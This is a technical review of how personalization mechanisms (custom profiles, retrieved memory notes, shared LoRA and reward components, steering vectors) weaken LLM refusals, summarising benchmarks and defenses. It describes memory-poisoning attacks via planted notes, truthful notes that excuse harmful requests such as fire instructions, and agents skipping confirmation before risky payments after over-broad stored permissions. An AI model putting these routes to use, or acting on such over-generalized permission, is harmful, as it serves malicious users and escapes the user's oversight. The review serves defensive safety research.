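Testing a single profile is easy. It needs no access to weights or activations, so it works on closed models, and a tester can change one detail at a time, as both studies did. But detecting small losses takes many requests. If a profile raises the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 3%, a test with 100 requests will give about three harmful answers instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. When profiles are free text, a developer can realistically test only a sample and then monitor the model's answers after deployment.

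A ChatGPT user can delete custom instructions or switch them off, but traces of them remain in earlier chats. OpenAI tells users who want to remove these traces to clear those chats. Deletion also can't remove information that ChatGPT has already sent to a third-party plug-in.

Finally, a profile doesn't change the model's weights, so one user's text can't weaken the model's refusals for anyone else, and its effect on that user's own answers ends when it is no longer in the prompt. These limits hold only while the operator keeps profiles out of training. OpenAI uses information from custom instructions to improve its models unless the user opts out, so a profile can later contribute to a change in the weights.

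## Memories retrieved for each query

Unlike a profile, retrieved memory gives the model text about the user that changes from query to query, so the same stored notes can change one answer a lot and have no effect on the next. How far the mechanism can move the model depends on what the notes contain and how many the system shows it.

### From a stored note to an answer

The system first writes notes from the user's conversations, such as "prefers short, blunt answers" or "hikes with her dogs at weekends". An embedding model, a separate small network, converts each note into a vector that represents its meaning. When the user asks something, the same network converts the query into a vector q, and the system compares q with each note's vector v:

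similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between a note's vector and the query's vector. The system ranks the notes by similarity and inserts the text of the top k into the prompt. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design and points out its weakness, which is that similarity measures whether a note and a query are about related things, not whether the note should affect the answer.

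Suppose the blunt user asks about freezing rice. A note that she cooks in large batches might score 0.6, the note about blunt answers 0.2 and the one about hiking 0.1. If k is 1, the model receives only the note about batches, and she gets the friendly paragraph again. Few questions resemble a preference about how to answer, so that preference often belongs in a profile instead. The simple rule also inserts k notes even when none is relevant.

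As with Das and colleagues' LPM, harmful requests need their own test, because they bring up notes that ordinary questions don't.

### Truthful notes and harmful requests

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure how harmless notes affect refusals. They used the chat histories of ten personas, which cover routines, hobbies, work and plans, from LoCoMo, the long-conversation test that Das and colleagues also used. Each of five memory systems used its own method to write and retrieve notes from these histories, and gave the model three notes per request.

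The 750 harmful requests came mostly from existing safety tests and covered eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and abuse. For the baseline, the models received the same prompt template without any information about the user. A classifier judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

The table gives the harmful-answer rate, averaged over the eight categories. The last column shows the smallest and largest relative increase over the baseline.

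| Model | No memory | LDAgent | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 28.6% | 24.5% | 27.1% | 28.1% | 29.3% | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 28.5% | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 23.0% | 20.9% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 24.9% | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 15.3% | 22.2% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 20.6% | 62–158% |
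| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 30.9% | 28.6% | 21.4% | 26.2% | 28.7% | 138–244% |

Memory raised the average in all 25 combinations. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest relative increase, but it also started with the highest rate. Without memory, GPT-4o was clearly safer than GPT-4o-mini, but with memory the two were about equal.

Some categories changed much more than the average. DeepSeek gave harmful answers to 1% of the self-harm requests without memory and to 20–40% with it. GPT-4o's rate on financial crime rose from 5% to 20–26%. GPT-4o-mini's rate on abuse was 52% without memory and fell slightly with four of the five systems.

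The baseline rates are high partly because some requests are mild, such as one asking the model to explain why the president is so stupid. The increases are still large, given that they come from three truthful sentences about somebody's life.

### How a note can excuse a request

Guo and colleagues call the failure intent legitimation. The model uses the notes to infer the purpose of a request, and harmless notes lead it to infer a harmless purpose. One of their personas, Audrey, often talks about hiking. When she makes a harmful request about fire, the system retrieves her hiking notes, and the model gives detailed instructions as if she had asked about campfires. Without the notes, it refuses. On another set of harmful requests, Audrey's history raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 5.8%.

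A reviewer would approve a note about hiking because it contains no instruction to be less careful. But the system retrieves the note when the user asks about fire, which is also when it best serves as an excuse for a less careful answer.

To test whether the topic of past conversations matters, Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme to some of the histories. They used five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. For each theme, they added five conversations to the histories of two personas. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or decreased in many others. When LDAgent supplied the notes, the average rate of harmful answers across all categories changed by less than one percentage point on each of the three models tested. The added conversations therefore seem to have affected which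 requests got harmful answers more than how many did.

Each theme had only two personas, so some of that pattern may come from the personas themselves. The researchers had also picked personas whose character conflicted least with the theme.

Harmful requests that fit the user's life got harmful answers more often. The researchers had a language model write 1,986 requests that referred to each persona's possessions, trips or plans and hid a harmful purpose behind a legitimate one. The test therefore involved a malicious user whose stored notes were truthful. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of these requests harmfully, about the same as for the ordinary requests. With MemOS, the rate was 29.3%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini already did worse on the new requests without memory (28.4% against 23.1%), so the wording alone made them harder for that model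 to refuse.

They also looked for the effect inside Qwen3-8B. They found the main direction along which its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Adding notes moved the activations for harmful requests along this direction, towards those for harmless ones. This fits the explanation, but the comparison lacks a control with notes on unrelated subjects. Any three sentences of everyday chat might cause the same shift by making the prompt more ordinary.

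### Retrieving fewer notes

Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to topic matching rather than the amount of memory, but another of their experiments qualifies this. They varied the number of notes shown to GPT-4o-mini and kept the histories and requests the same, which tests capacity directly. In a separate comparison, they kept three notes and turned on the memory system's own profile of the user.

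| Harmful-answer rate, GPT-4o-mini | No notes | 1 note | 3 notes | 5 notes | 10 notes | 3 notes and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAgent | 23.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 33.6% |
| MemOS | 23.1% | 26.4% | 28.7% | 29.4% | 31.9% | 35.4% |

The rate rose each time the number of notes increased. Cutting the notes from ten to one removed about three quarters of the damage with LDAgent and nearly two thirds with MemOS. This supports limiting capacity within a single mechanism, at least for this model. The two findings are compatible, because a longer list of notes is more likely to include one that makes the request seem acceptable.

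Limiting retrieval to one note didn't bring the rate back to the baseline, though. The note still retrieved is the one most similar to the request. A strict limit also makes the model less useful. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving more notes at first helped a model answer questions about the user, but scores on most of their safety measures got worse as the number of notes grew.

Adding the profile raised the rate by 5.6 percentage points with LDAgent and 6.7 with MemOS, a larger increase than adding seven more notes caused. On self-harm requests, the rate with MemOS rose from 21.8% to 33.0%. The researchers did not test the profile without notes, so it might have less effect alone. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on ordinary questions, a profile also caused more unwanted change than retrieved notes did.

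### Are abstract notes safer?

Guo and colleagues conclude from the differences between the five systems that detailed notes do the most damage and abstract ones the least. Mem0, their example of an abstract system, had the smallest increase on four of the five models. But on GPT-4o, the smallest increase came from A-Mem, which they count among the detailed systems. A-Mem raised the rate by 10.0 points, compared with 12.6 for Mem0.

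Their examples also make the explanation doubtful. For one request from Audrey, Mem0 returned fragments, such as a note that she would take a look at a tip, while MemOS and MemU returned more abstract statements about how nature makes her feel. Mem0 may have done less harm on most models because its notes gave the model less information to use. The systems also differ in how they search and format their notes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of abstraction.

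In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison, and their results point the other way. They gave a model either the transcript of an earlier session or a note the same model had written about it, and kept everything else the same. They loaded the memory whole, without retrieval, and measured unsafe actions by AI agents instead of answers to harmful requests.

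In the earlier sessions, an agent did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking. The agent then faced simulated tasks with much more at stake, such as a large payment to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With transcripts, they did so 10% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and task, and with notes, 35% to 81% of the time. Notes did more harm than transcripts in all eight comparisons.

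The notes usually left out the limits on what the user had said, and a judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original instruction. For example, "You don't need to keep asking", said about a clean-up, became a rule never to ask before acting. A model given the transcript instead could still see that the permission concerned a to-do file. But transcripts also led to unsafe actions, and for some models they did about as much harm as notes on tasks with a long batch of decisions.

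Condensing a conversation into notes can remove a detail that would excuse a harmful request, but it can also remove the condition that kept a preference harmless. Reading the notes isn't a reliable way to find the dangerous ones. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions.

### Reminders and filters

Guo and colleagues tested a two-step remedy. Before answering, the model flags any retrieved notes that might make the request seem acceptable. It then writes itself a short reminder not to use personal information as a justification, and answers with the notes and the reminder in the prompt.

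| GPT-4o-mini | Harmful answers, before → after | LoCoMo score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% → 19.6% | 44.2 → 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% → 19.4% | 34.7 → 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% → 24.1% | 30.0 → 24.4 or 21.2 |

The paper gives two different final scores for A-Mem, and either one means a serious drop in performance. LoCoMo measures only recall, not whether the answers still suited the user.

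With MemOS and MemU, the rate fell below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini had without memory. Undoing the effect of the notes can't explain the whole drop. The reminder is also a general warning about harmful requests, so it might have made the model without memory safer too. Guo and colleagues argue that because the remedy worked, intent legitimation is the main cause of the damage, but to support this they would need to give the same reminder to the model without memory.

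They also didn't test how often the reminder causes refusals of harmless requests. Their instructions for writing the reminder list expressions of distress or hopelessness as reasons to refuse, so the model could refuse a lonely user who wants to talk, even though the notes would have improved its answer.

Zhang and colleagues filter the notes before the model sees them, using MemGate, a network with 9 million parameters that all users share. From the query and a note, MemGate computes a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each of the 384 entries in the note's vector. The system applies the multipliers, recalculates the similarity and ranks the notes again. They trained MemGate on 1,640 examples, each containing a query, a suitable note and an unsuitable one.

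They tested the filter on an attack. The user first plants harmless-looking notes by chatting about, say, a fictional project, and later makes a harmful request that the project seems to explain. Without memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no harmful answers at all. With planted notes, GPT-5.1 gave them 11% to 14% of the time across four memory systems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 18% to 22% of the time. A perfect score without memory therefore didn't protect these newer models. (The rates aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because a different classifier judged the answers. It put GPT-4o-mini at 2.5% without memory instead of 23.1%.)

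In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 16.8% to 4.4% with MemGate, and its LoCoMo score rose from 38.9 to 40.8. The test doesn't show whether the filter would catch Audrey's notes, which nobody planted.

The researchers did test a different problem with honest users, in which notes about traits such as impatience change an agent's tool settings. For example, an agent might skip validation or turn off logging because the user generally likes things quick. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose such settings in 23% of cases without memory and 77% to 91% with it. MemGate reduced this to between 26% and 29%.

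### Sorting notes by part of life

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept all the notes in the prompt and changed only their layout. A language model sorted them under headings such as health, finance and employment, and in the best version it could add headings of its own. The headings are meant to help a model ignore the health notes when it answers a work question.

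The table below shows results for seven models on PersistBench, which measures three kinds of failure. The first column covers answers that bring in notes from an unrelated part of the user's life, the second covers answers that agree with the user's stored beliefs rather than with the truth, and the third covers answers that fail to use a helpful note.

| Average over seven models | Unrelated notes used | Agreement over truth | Helpful note not used |
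|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of all notes | 56.2% | 96.5% | 23.3% |
| Notes under flexible headings | about 47% | about 95% | 20.7% |
| Only notes above a similarity of 0.5 | 24.4% | – | 71.3% |

The headings reduced the use of unrelated notes by 8.8 points without making the models ignore helpful ones. They hardly changed the models' agreement with the user's beliefs. Retrieval with a similarity threshold reduced the use of unrelated notes far more, but the models then missed most of the helpful ones.

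These are measures of drift, and the experiment included no harmful requests. Headings may not prevent intent legitimation, because they help a model ignore notes on other subjects, while the notes that weakened refusals in PS-Bench were mostly on the same subject as the request. For example, a harmful medical question would still lead the model to the health notes.

### Real changes of mind and planted notes

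Filters and headings deal with notes that the system has already stored. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) addresses the earlier decision about what to store. Suppose the system has recorded that a user likes detailed explanations, and six weeks later it reads that she wants short summaries with no code. She may have changed jobs, want this only in meetings, or be joking. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document that the system read.

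A simple system might decide by how old the existing note is and where the new sentence came from. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for any rule that uses only these two facts:

share of planted notes accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two facts distinguish real changes from an attacker's best imitation. If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects 10% of real changes must accept at least 60% of that attacker's notes.

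Their system, also called CAPTURE, uses the whole conversation history. It can keep the old note, add a new one, restrict a note to one context, replace it, quarantine the new claim or ask the user. Quarantined claims can't affect answers, and the system deletes them after about two weeks unless something confirms them. Lasting preferences fade slowly, while momentary ones fade within days.

The researchers tested it on 480 simulated histories in which some changes were real and some planted.

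| Method | Real changes followed | Planted notes that worked | The same, against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% | – |
| Accept only what the user typed | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE followed nearly as many real changes as the method that accepted notes most readily, and it let through far fewer planted notes. Its training data explains part of this result, since a simpler network trained on the same labels let through only 15.9% of planted notes. When the attacker had CAPTURE's weights and searched for wordings that would get past it, CAPTURE lost its security advantage. A rule that accepts only what the user typed was then about as secure, although it ignored more real changes. Users sometimes paste in text that an attacker wrote, and the rule let through 43.6% of planted notes that arrived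 this way, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE.

In these tests, a planted note succeeded if it changed the answer as the attacker intended, even if only the style changed. The researchers measured harmful answers separately, on requests where a user's preference conflicts with a safety rule. On those requests, 9.8% of answers were harmful with no personalization, 8.0% with CAPTURE and 13.5% with the method that trusts the most recent statement.

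These rates are close together partly because every method used the same final check. The model wrote eight candidate answers, a separate classifier scored their risk without seeing the notes, and the system discarded any that scored above a fixed limit. If none were left, the system refused. No stored note could change the limit. When the researchers removed the limit from CAPTURE, the harmful-answer rate roughly tripled.

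Audrey's hiking notes would probably pass CAPTURE's authenticity test because they are true. The final check is more relevant to her case because its classifier doesn't see the notes, so they can't make a dangerous answer look acceptable. Hossain and colleagues did not test this check on truthful notes like hers, and the classifier might still miss the danger if the answer itself presents dangerous instructions as campfire advice.

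## Shared components with a few adjustable numbers per user

Users can put almost anything into a profile or a stored note, so a provider can't test every version in advance. Some designs try to avoid this problem by giving all users the same trained components. The provider can test these components once, and each user's data determines only how much of each one applies. The simplest example is Bo and colleagues' scale from budget to luxury, which uses one shared vector and one number per user.

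### One LoRA with sixteen settings

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to LoRA in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*. Their system, LatentPersonal, trains one rank-16 LoRA for everybody. Such a LoRA is a sum of 16 pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one direction to the output. LatentPersonal multiplies each piece by a number that belongs to the user:

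ΔW = z₁b₁a₁ᵀ + z₂b₂a₂ᵀ + … + z₁₆b₁₆a₁₆ᵀ

For an input x, the product a₁·x measures how strongly the first pattern is present, b₁ is the direction that the first piece adds, and z₁ is the user's setting for it. If the third piece shortened answers, the blunt user might have a z₃ of 2 and a more talkative user a z₃ of −1. In practice the pieces are not labeled by effect. Each layer has its own a's and b's, but each user's 16 settings are the same in every layer.

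The frozen model processes a few of the user's past exchanges, and a small network converts its average activations into z, so the user doesn't choose the numbers herself. Chen and colleagues trained this network and the LoRA together on other people's data. They computed z from some of a person's exchanges and adjusted both parts to make that person's other answers more probable. Neither part therefore needs further training for a new user. Computing z from one exchange takes about 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to train a LoRA on it.

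In another version, the shared component is a soft prompt, and each of the user's numbers scales one virtual token.

Training penalizes values of z that are far from a standard bell curve, but this is only a soft limit. By the paper's formula, moving one number from 0 to 5 adds about 0.125 to the training loss, and nothing restricts the numbers after training. A provider who wanted a hard limit would have to add one, for example by scaling down any z whose length exceeds a set maximum.

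Chen and colleagues tested LatentPersonal on four benchmarks. The table shows results for two of them with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the content of each answer suited the user on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | HiCUPID, 1 exchange | HiCUPID, 16 exchanges | PersonaMem, 1 exchange | PersonaMem, 16 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 3.57 | 3.57 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
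| Past exchanges in the prompt | 3.85 | 6.55 | 4.87 | 7.32 |
| LoRA for each user | 5.57 | 6.55 | 5.97 | 7.66 |
| LatentPersonal | 5.95 | 6.44 | 6.14 | 6.64 |

With one past exchange, LatentPersonal scored highest, though its lead over a per-user LoRA was within the margin of error (about 0.4 points either way). With 16 exchanges it no longer led, and on PersonaMem it was a full point behind, a gap larger than the margins of error. Sixteen numbers may be too few to hold everything that 16 exchanges reveal about someone. But when the test was repeated with Qwen2.5 7B, LatentPersonal scored 7.49 and the per-user LoRA 7.32, so the shortfall doesn't hold for every model.

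None of these experiments included harmful requests, so LatentPersonal's effect on refusals is unknown. As with Bo and colleagues' sliders, a provider would have to test both positive and negative settings of each number.

Sharing a component also doesn't guarantee that the per-user part is small. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), users share one of LoRA's two thin matrices, but each has a private version of the other. At rank 4, each user needs 16,384 private numbers to adapt a single weight matrix of width 4,096.

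### How much the user's own numbers add

Chen and colleagues also deliberately gave the model the wrong numbers, either the average of the training users' numbers or numbers computed for a different person. For comparison, they trained an ordinary LoRA on the same data without user numbers. The table gives results on HiCUPID with one past exchange. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

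| Numbers used | ROUGE-1 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.416 | 5.95 |
| The average user's | 0.379 | 5.64 |
| Another user's | 0.337 | 5.48 |
| None, with one ordinary LoRA for everyone | 0.371 | 5.38 |
| None, base model | 0.161 | 3.57 |

The ordinary LoRA treats all users alike, yet it produced about four fifths of the gain in ROUGE-1 and three quarters of the gain in the rating. Much of the apparent personalization here is probably the model learning what this benchmark's answers generally look like. A provider can test this shared change before the model has any users.

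LatentPersonal scored about the same with four numbers per user (0.417 and 6.12) as with 64 (0.396 and 6.10). The rank of the shared LoRA changed along with this number, so the four-number version also had fewer shared parameters.

When the researchers shrank z to a quarter of its length, the model kept about three quarters of its gain in ROUGE-1 and two thirds of its gain in the rating. Doubling the length made both scores slightly worse. A provider who cuts the permitted length by 75% therefore can't assume that the effect will also shrink by 75%. These scores measure how well the answers suit the user, and any effect on refusals could change differently with length.

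### Mixing shared reward scores

Reward models can use the same design. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, with a name easily confused with LoRA, in *LoRe*. It trains a set of k shared reward functions and scores an answer y to a request x for a particular user as

r(x, y) = c₁R₁(x, y) + c₂R₂(x, y) + … + c_kR_k(x, y)

The user's weights c₁ to c_k can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the shared scores. Bose and colleagues chose k by testing values from 2 to 50. For a new user, they keep the shared functions fixed and learn only the weights, using a few of the user's choices between pairs of answers.

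They ran no safety tests, but their rule is useful for safety because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Suppose three shared functions score a refusal above a harmful answer by 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2. The refusal then scores at least 0.5 higher whatever the user's weights, so testing the three functions covers every possible user for that pair of answers.

The guarantee disappears if weights can be negative. With weights of −1, 1 and 1, the refusal in the example loses by 0.3. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows weights of either sign. Its system shows the user pairs of answers and has her choose one from each, selecting each pair to reduce the uncertainty about her weights as much as possible. It then uses her reward function to guide the language model as it generates text. After 10 choices, people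 preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

A fitted model can end up with a negative weight by accident. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) also allows both positive and negative weights. In 13 of its 1,000 fits with a single shared component, the user's total weight was negative, which reversed the model's ranking of every pair. If the shared component had included a preference for refusing harmful requests, the negative weight would have reversed that too.

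Even with LoRe's rule, the guarantee covers only the scores of pairs the provider has tested. A language model that searches for high-scoring answers may find a harmful one that nobody compared with a refusal.

### A worst-case bound for steering

We can do a similar calculation for steering vectors if we limit the user's numbers. The following example uses invented values and assumes the linear score model, in which the model refuses a request when w·h is above 0.

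Let V be a matrix whose columns are the shared steering vectors, and let z be the user's numbers. The steered activation is h + Vz, and its refusal score is

w·(h + Vz) = w·h + z·(Vᵀw)

Vᵀw is the list of overlaps between w and each shared vector. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so if the provider limits the length of z to B (here a number, not LoRA's matrix), then

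size of the shift ≤ B × ‖Vᵀw‖

Suppose there are three shared vectors with overlaps of 0.6, 0 and −0.3. The vector of overlaps has length √(0.36 + 0 + 0.09), or about 0.67. With B = 2, no user can shift the score by more than 1.34. A harmful request that scores 1 could therefore lose its refusal, and the provider would need B below 1.49 to rule that out.

The worst case is a user whose three numbers are about −1.79, 0 and 0.89. Testing the vectors one at a time would miss it, because the first alone lowers the score by at most 1.2 and the third alone by at most 0.6.

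How the numbers are limited also affects how far the score can move. If each number can be set independently between −2 and 2, a user can set the first and third to their extremes and lower the score by 2 × (0.6 + 0.3), or 1.8. Under LoRe's rule, the shift is a weighted average of the three overlaps, so the score can fall by at most 0.3.

The provider could also remove each vector's overlap with w by replacing v with v − (v·w)w, where w has length 1. Every entry of Vᵀw is then zero, so the bound is zero at that layer for any B. Building the shared vectors with safety examples, as STEER-BIND does, might also reduce the overlap, but wouldn't necessarily make it zero.

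### Why the bound is not a safety guarantee

The bound applies only to the layer where the system adds the vectors. Later layers are nonlinear, so a vector with no overlap can still weaken refusals, especially if it is long. Removing the overlap may even encourage a provider to relax the limit on length, since B no longer appears to matter.

Refusal also has several components. A provider can calculate a separate bound for each known refusal direction, but not for one that nobody has found. The margin is uncertain too. It was 1 in the example because the request scored 1, but a user may send a request that scores 0.2, and the provider can measure only the requests it tests.

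For a shared LoRA, the overlaps aren't even fixed. If a LoRA's output goes straight into the activations, its pieces shift the refusal score by

z₁(a₁·x)(b₁·w) + z₂(a₂·x)(b₂·w) + …

This addition depends on the input x, as in any LoRA, so the provider would need a bound on a₁·x for every possible request. LatentPersonal also uses the same z in every layer, so the input to a later layer already depends on z, and the total shift is not proportional to z.

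Soft prompts follow the formula even less well. Llama models rescale each vector to a standard size before it enters attention. Shrinking a virtual token to a tenth of its length therefore has almost no effect on the keys and values it produces in the first layer, while changing its sign reverses them. The length still matters in later layers, where it affects how the token combines with what earlier layers added. But multiplying a limit on the length of z by a constant doesn't give a limit on the shift.

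Such a system therefore still needs tests with harmful requests, and the number of tests depends on how many settings users can reach.

### Eight presets or eight sliders

A provider that offers eight fixed presets has eight versions of the model to test. If it instead offers eight sliders with five levels each, it has 5⁸, or 390,625. With 330 harmful requests per test, the number Taraghi and colleagues used, testing every version would require 2,640 answers for the presets and about 129 million for the sliders.

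If the sliders' effects simply added up, the provider could run 33 tests, one with every slider at neutral and one for each of the four other levels of each slider, and calculate the rest. It would still have to add the effects together, not just check that each slider passes on its own. If each slider can lower a refusal score by 0.15, no single slider endangers the refusal of a request that scores 1, but all eight together can lower the score by 1.2.

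Nonlinear effects make the calculation unreliable, and testing every pair of sliders would add 448 tests without covering combinations of three or more. The provider could instead test a random sample. If 300 random combinations all passed, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all combinations were unsafe. Nearly 4,000 combinations could still be unsafe, and a user looking for one wouldn't choose at random.

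LatentPersonal's numbers are continuous, so there are far more combinations than any provider could list. A provider could instead round each user's z to the nearest of a few tested presets. Chen and colleagues' experiment, which gave users numbers that weren't their own, gives a rough idea of how much of the gain this would lose. Giving everyone the average user's numbers, in effect a single preset, kept about 85% of the gain over the base model. Giving people somebody else's numbers kept 69% of the gain in ROUGE-1 and 80% of the gain in the rating. Several well-chosen presets would probably do better than the average, but a user who gets the wrong one might be better off with the average.

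### Users the menu does not suit

How much accuracy is lost by restricting the available options depends on how much people's tastes differ. Eldagla and colleagues measured this loss with 60 synthetic users whose preferences they designed to conflict. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of their choices, hardly better than guessing, while each user's own direction predicted 91%.

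The rule against negative weights also lowered LoRe's accuracy. With one shared component, LoRe can't represent a user who dislikes what others like, so it got 51% right. A method that allowed negative weights got 89%, also with one component. LoRe caught up when it had two components, since one can reward what the other penalizes. For safety, a provider would want two such components to differ on style but not on harmful requests. For instance, one could reward short answers and the other long ones, while both scored refusals above harmful answers.

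The individual weights made no measurable difference in predicting real people's choices. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in 75 countries, compared with 62.5% for one shared reward model. But Eldagla and colleagues say LoRe's developers told them that a bug in the released data preparation had affected the published accuracies. In their corrected comparison on another dataset, Community Alignment, LoRe did about 3 points worse than the unmodified reward model.

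Their own method did 3 points better, but the whole gain came from the part that all users share. Removing the individual part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even though half of the 200 users supplied at least 225 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, individual weights made predictions about 1.2 points worse. This fits the objection in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) that earlier methods treat uncertain estimates of a user's weights as exact.

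These results suggest that most people may lose very little by being restricted to shared preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial individual preference to the PRISM data, their method found it and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect strong individual tastes. They caution that it might miss tastes that are weaker or that the reward model represents differently.

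An average over 200 users can also hide a large loss for one of them. If one user's accuracy fell by 40 points, the average would fall by 0.2 points, about as much as it varied between training runs. A provider should look at the users who lose the most as well as the average.

Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared typical and unusual users in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*. Their system converts a user's review of an album into a vector, subtracts the average vector of other people's reviews of the same album, and passes both the original vector and the difference to a frozen model as virtual tokens. They then split users into two halves by how far their reviews were from the overall average. Personalization helped the more unusual half more. The system doesn't use a short list of settings, but these users probably have the most to lose from a list that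 covers only common tastes.

How a provider trains the components also affects whose tastes they include. Eldagla and colleagues pooled all comparisons, so a user who supplied 250 of them counted ten times as much as one who supplied 25. Bose and colleagues gave each user equal weight. Even with equal weights, a preference that few people share has little influence on the components, and a new user with that preference can't add a component for it.

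If none of the components shortens answers, the blunt user can't get short answers from any setting, but she can still ask for them in words. A provider could allow this by combining the eight presets with a free-text profile, but then it could no longer test every combination.
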